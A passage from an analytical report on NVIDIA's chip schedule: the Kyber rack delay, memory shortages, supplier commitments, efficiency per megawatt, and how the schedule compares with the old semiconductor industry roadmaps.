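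News of a delay to Kyber, the rack that was to join 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, came a week later. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, suppliers could not yet make the rack's central circuit board in quantity. NVIDIA had planned to join two existing racks as a fallback but dropped the idea when cloud companies objected to the design and the work of running it. A larger system, which links eight racks optically, will probably be late too. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, this left NVIDIA with no proven way to build Rubin Ultra systems larger than its current rack.

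### Memory shortages and prices

Memory is also scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* says the shortage has led NVIDIA to test versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 billion bytes, a third less than Rubin has. A model with 1.6 trillion weights in FP4 takes up about 900 billion bytes, which would have fitted on one of the original four-die chips. It needs four Rubin GPUs, or five chips with 192 billion bytes each, not counting memory for users' contexts.

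Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. If Rubin cost 80% more than the B200, it would provide no more computing per dollar in FP16, but nearly twice as much in FP4 without sparsity.

### NVIDIA's schedule and the old roadmap

For several years NVIDIA has announced its future chips in advance and aimed to release a new one every year. Suppliers and customers plan around these dates, as chipmakers and toolmakers once planned around the industry roadmaps, but the two kinds of schedule differ in important ways:

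| | Industry roadmaps, 1992 to 2016 | NVIDIA's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Industry associations | One company |
| Content | Technical targets for up to 15 years | Products and features for about two years |
| Who invests by it | Competing chipmakers and their suppliers | NVIDIA's suppliers, server makers and customers |
| After a miss | The next edition changed the date | NVIDIA changes the product or the date |

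According to ServeTheHome, more than 80 partners make parts for NVIDIA's racks at over 350 sites in 30 countries. The Kyber delay shows that even a mundane part can delay the rest.

NVIDIA can do something that the old roadmap committees could not, which is to pay suppliers to be ready. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than four times its revenue in the latest quarter. The earlier example of five suppliers shows why such money matters. Without it, a supplier had to be more than 57% confident that the other four would be on time. Suppose that a buyer promises to pay a punctual supplier G million dollars if any of the others is late. Aiming for the early date then pays better when:

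40p + (G − 10)(1 − p) > 10p + 30(1 − p)

The required confidence p is (40 − G)/(70 − G), where G is the amount the buyer promises, in millions of dollars. A promise of $20 million lowers p to 40%, and a promise of $40 million lowers it to zero. The buyer takes over the risk and loses the money if the other parts are late.

A miss can still hurt suppliers. Shares in several Asian suppliers fell sharply after the report about Kyber, although The Decoder notes that analysts mostly blamed profit-taking rather than weaker AI spending. The miss also gave AMD and Google more time to catch up, though NVIDIA could keep selling its existing rack.

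### What buyers with limited electricity want

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip. Ho and colleagues estimated that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its price. Efficiency matters to buyers mainly because many cannot get more power. At a site with a fixed supply, every watt saved on one chip is available for another.

NVIDIA now describes Rubin's performance for a whole data centre as well as for a single chip. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it used a 100-megawatt data centre as its unit and ranked output per watt and reliability above raw speed. Peddie writes that NVIDIA wants the industry to judge AI hardware mainly by useful output per watt.

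NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of everything else in the building. The GPU alone is reportedly rated at almost that much. The figure depends on software that runs the chips at more efficient settings, which NVIDIA says makes room for up to 40% more GPUs. Without it, the site would hold about 29,000. NVIDIA still counts all 40,000 at full peak speed, which they may not sustain at lower power. Even if they do, a 40% gain equals about one year of progress at a doubling every two years, and operators can make it only once.

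Output per megawatt is useful to a buyer who knows which models the site will run. It would make a poor long-term target for an industry because it varies so much with the test. NVIDIA claims that Rubin produces up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 on one model, and 10 to 30 times as many as the newer GB300 on another. Transistor density was much easier to define and check.

### Whether AI chips have an organising expectation

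The best evidence that NVIDIA's dates set the industry's pace is the money that other companies have committed to them. Suppliers expand their factories for chips that do not exist yet, and customers design buildings to hold them. Rivals seem to aim for similar dates. Wccftech reports that AMD's MI500 is due in the second half of 2027, when NVIDIA planned to release Rubin Ultra. The schedule may also push companies too hard, as Moore's Law probably did at Intel. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA's yearly pace is running up against the limits of what its suppliers can make.

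The main objection is that the schedule sets no rate of improvement. The old roadmaps gave a line width for each year, so anyone could see whether the industry had met it. NVIDIA can halve the size of Rubin Ultra, keep the name and still release it in 2027. In November 2026 the company said its roadmap was "on track", but it did not specify in its results for the quarter which version of the roadmap it meant. NVIDIA can also meet a yearly date with very different rates of progress. Rubin arrived on time but had lower FP16 efficiency than the B200.

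NVIDIA also does not control the whole market. SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic trains Claude on Google's TPUs and runs much of its coding agent on Amazon's Trainium. These companies do not have to wait if NVIDIA is late, but they still have reason to watch its plans because they compete for some of the same memory and manufacturing capacity.

On balance, companies do plan around NVIDIA's schedule, but they are mainly its suppliers and customers, and the schedule covers when new products will arrive. No comparable expectation exists for the efficiency of AI chips. The Department of Energy's 100-fold target has the quantity and date that such an expectation needs, but chipmakers have not planned their products around it.

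Jensen Huang, who had for years announced NVIDIA's plans, resigned in November 2026. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the share price fell for a week, then partly recovered when the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, raised the forecast for revenue growth in the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%. This suggests that the schedule depends more on orders and contracts than on Huang, but NVIDIA's customers had placed many of those orders before he resigned.
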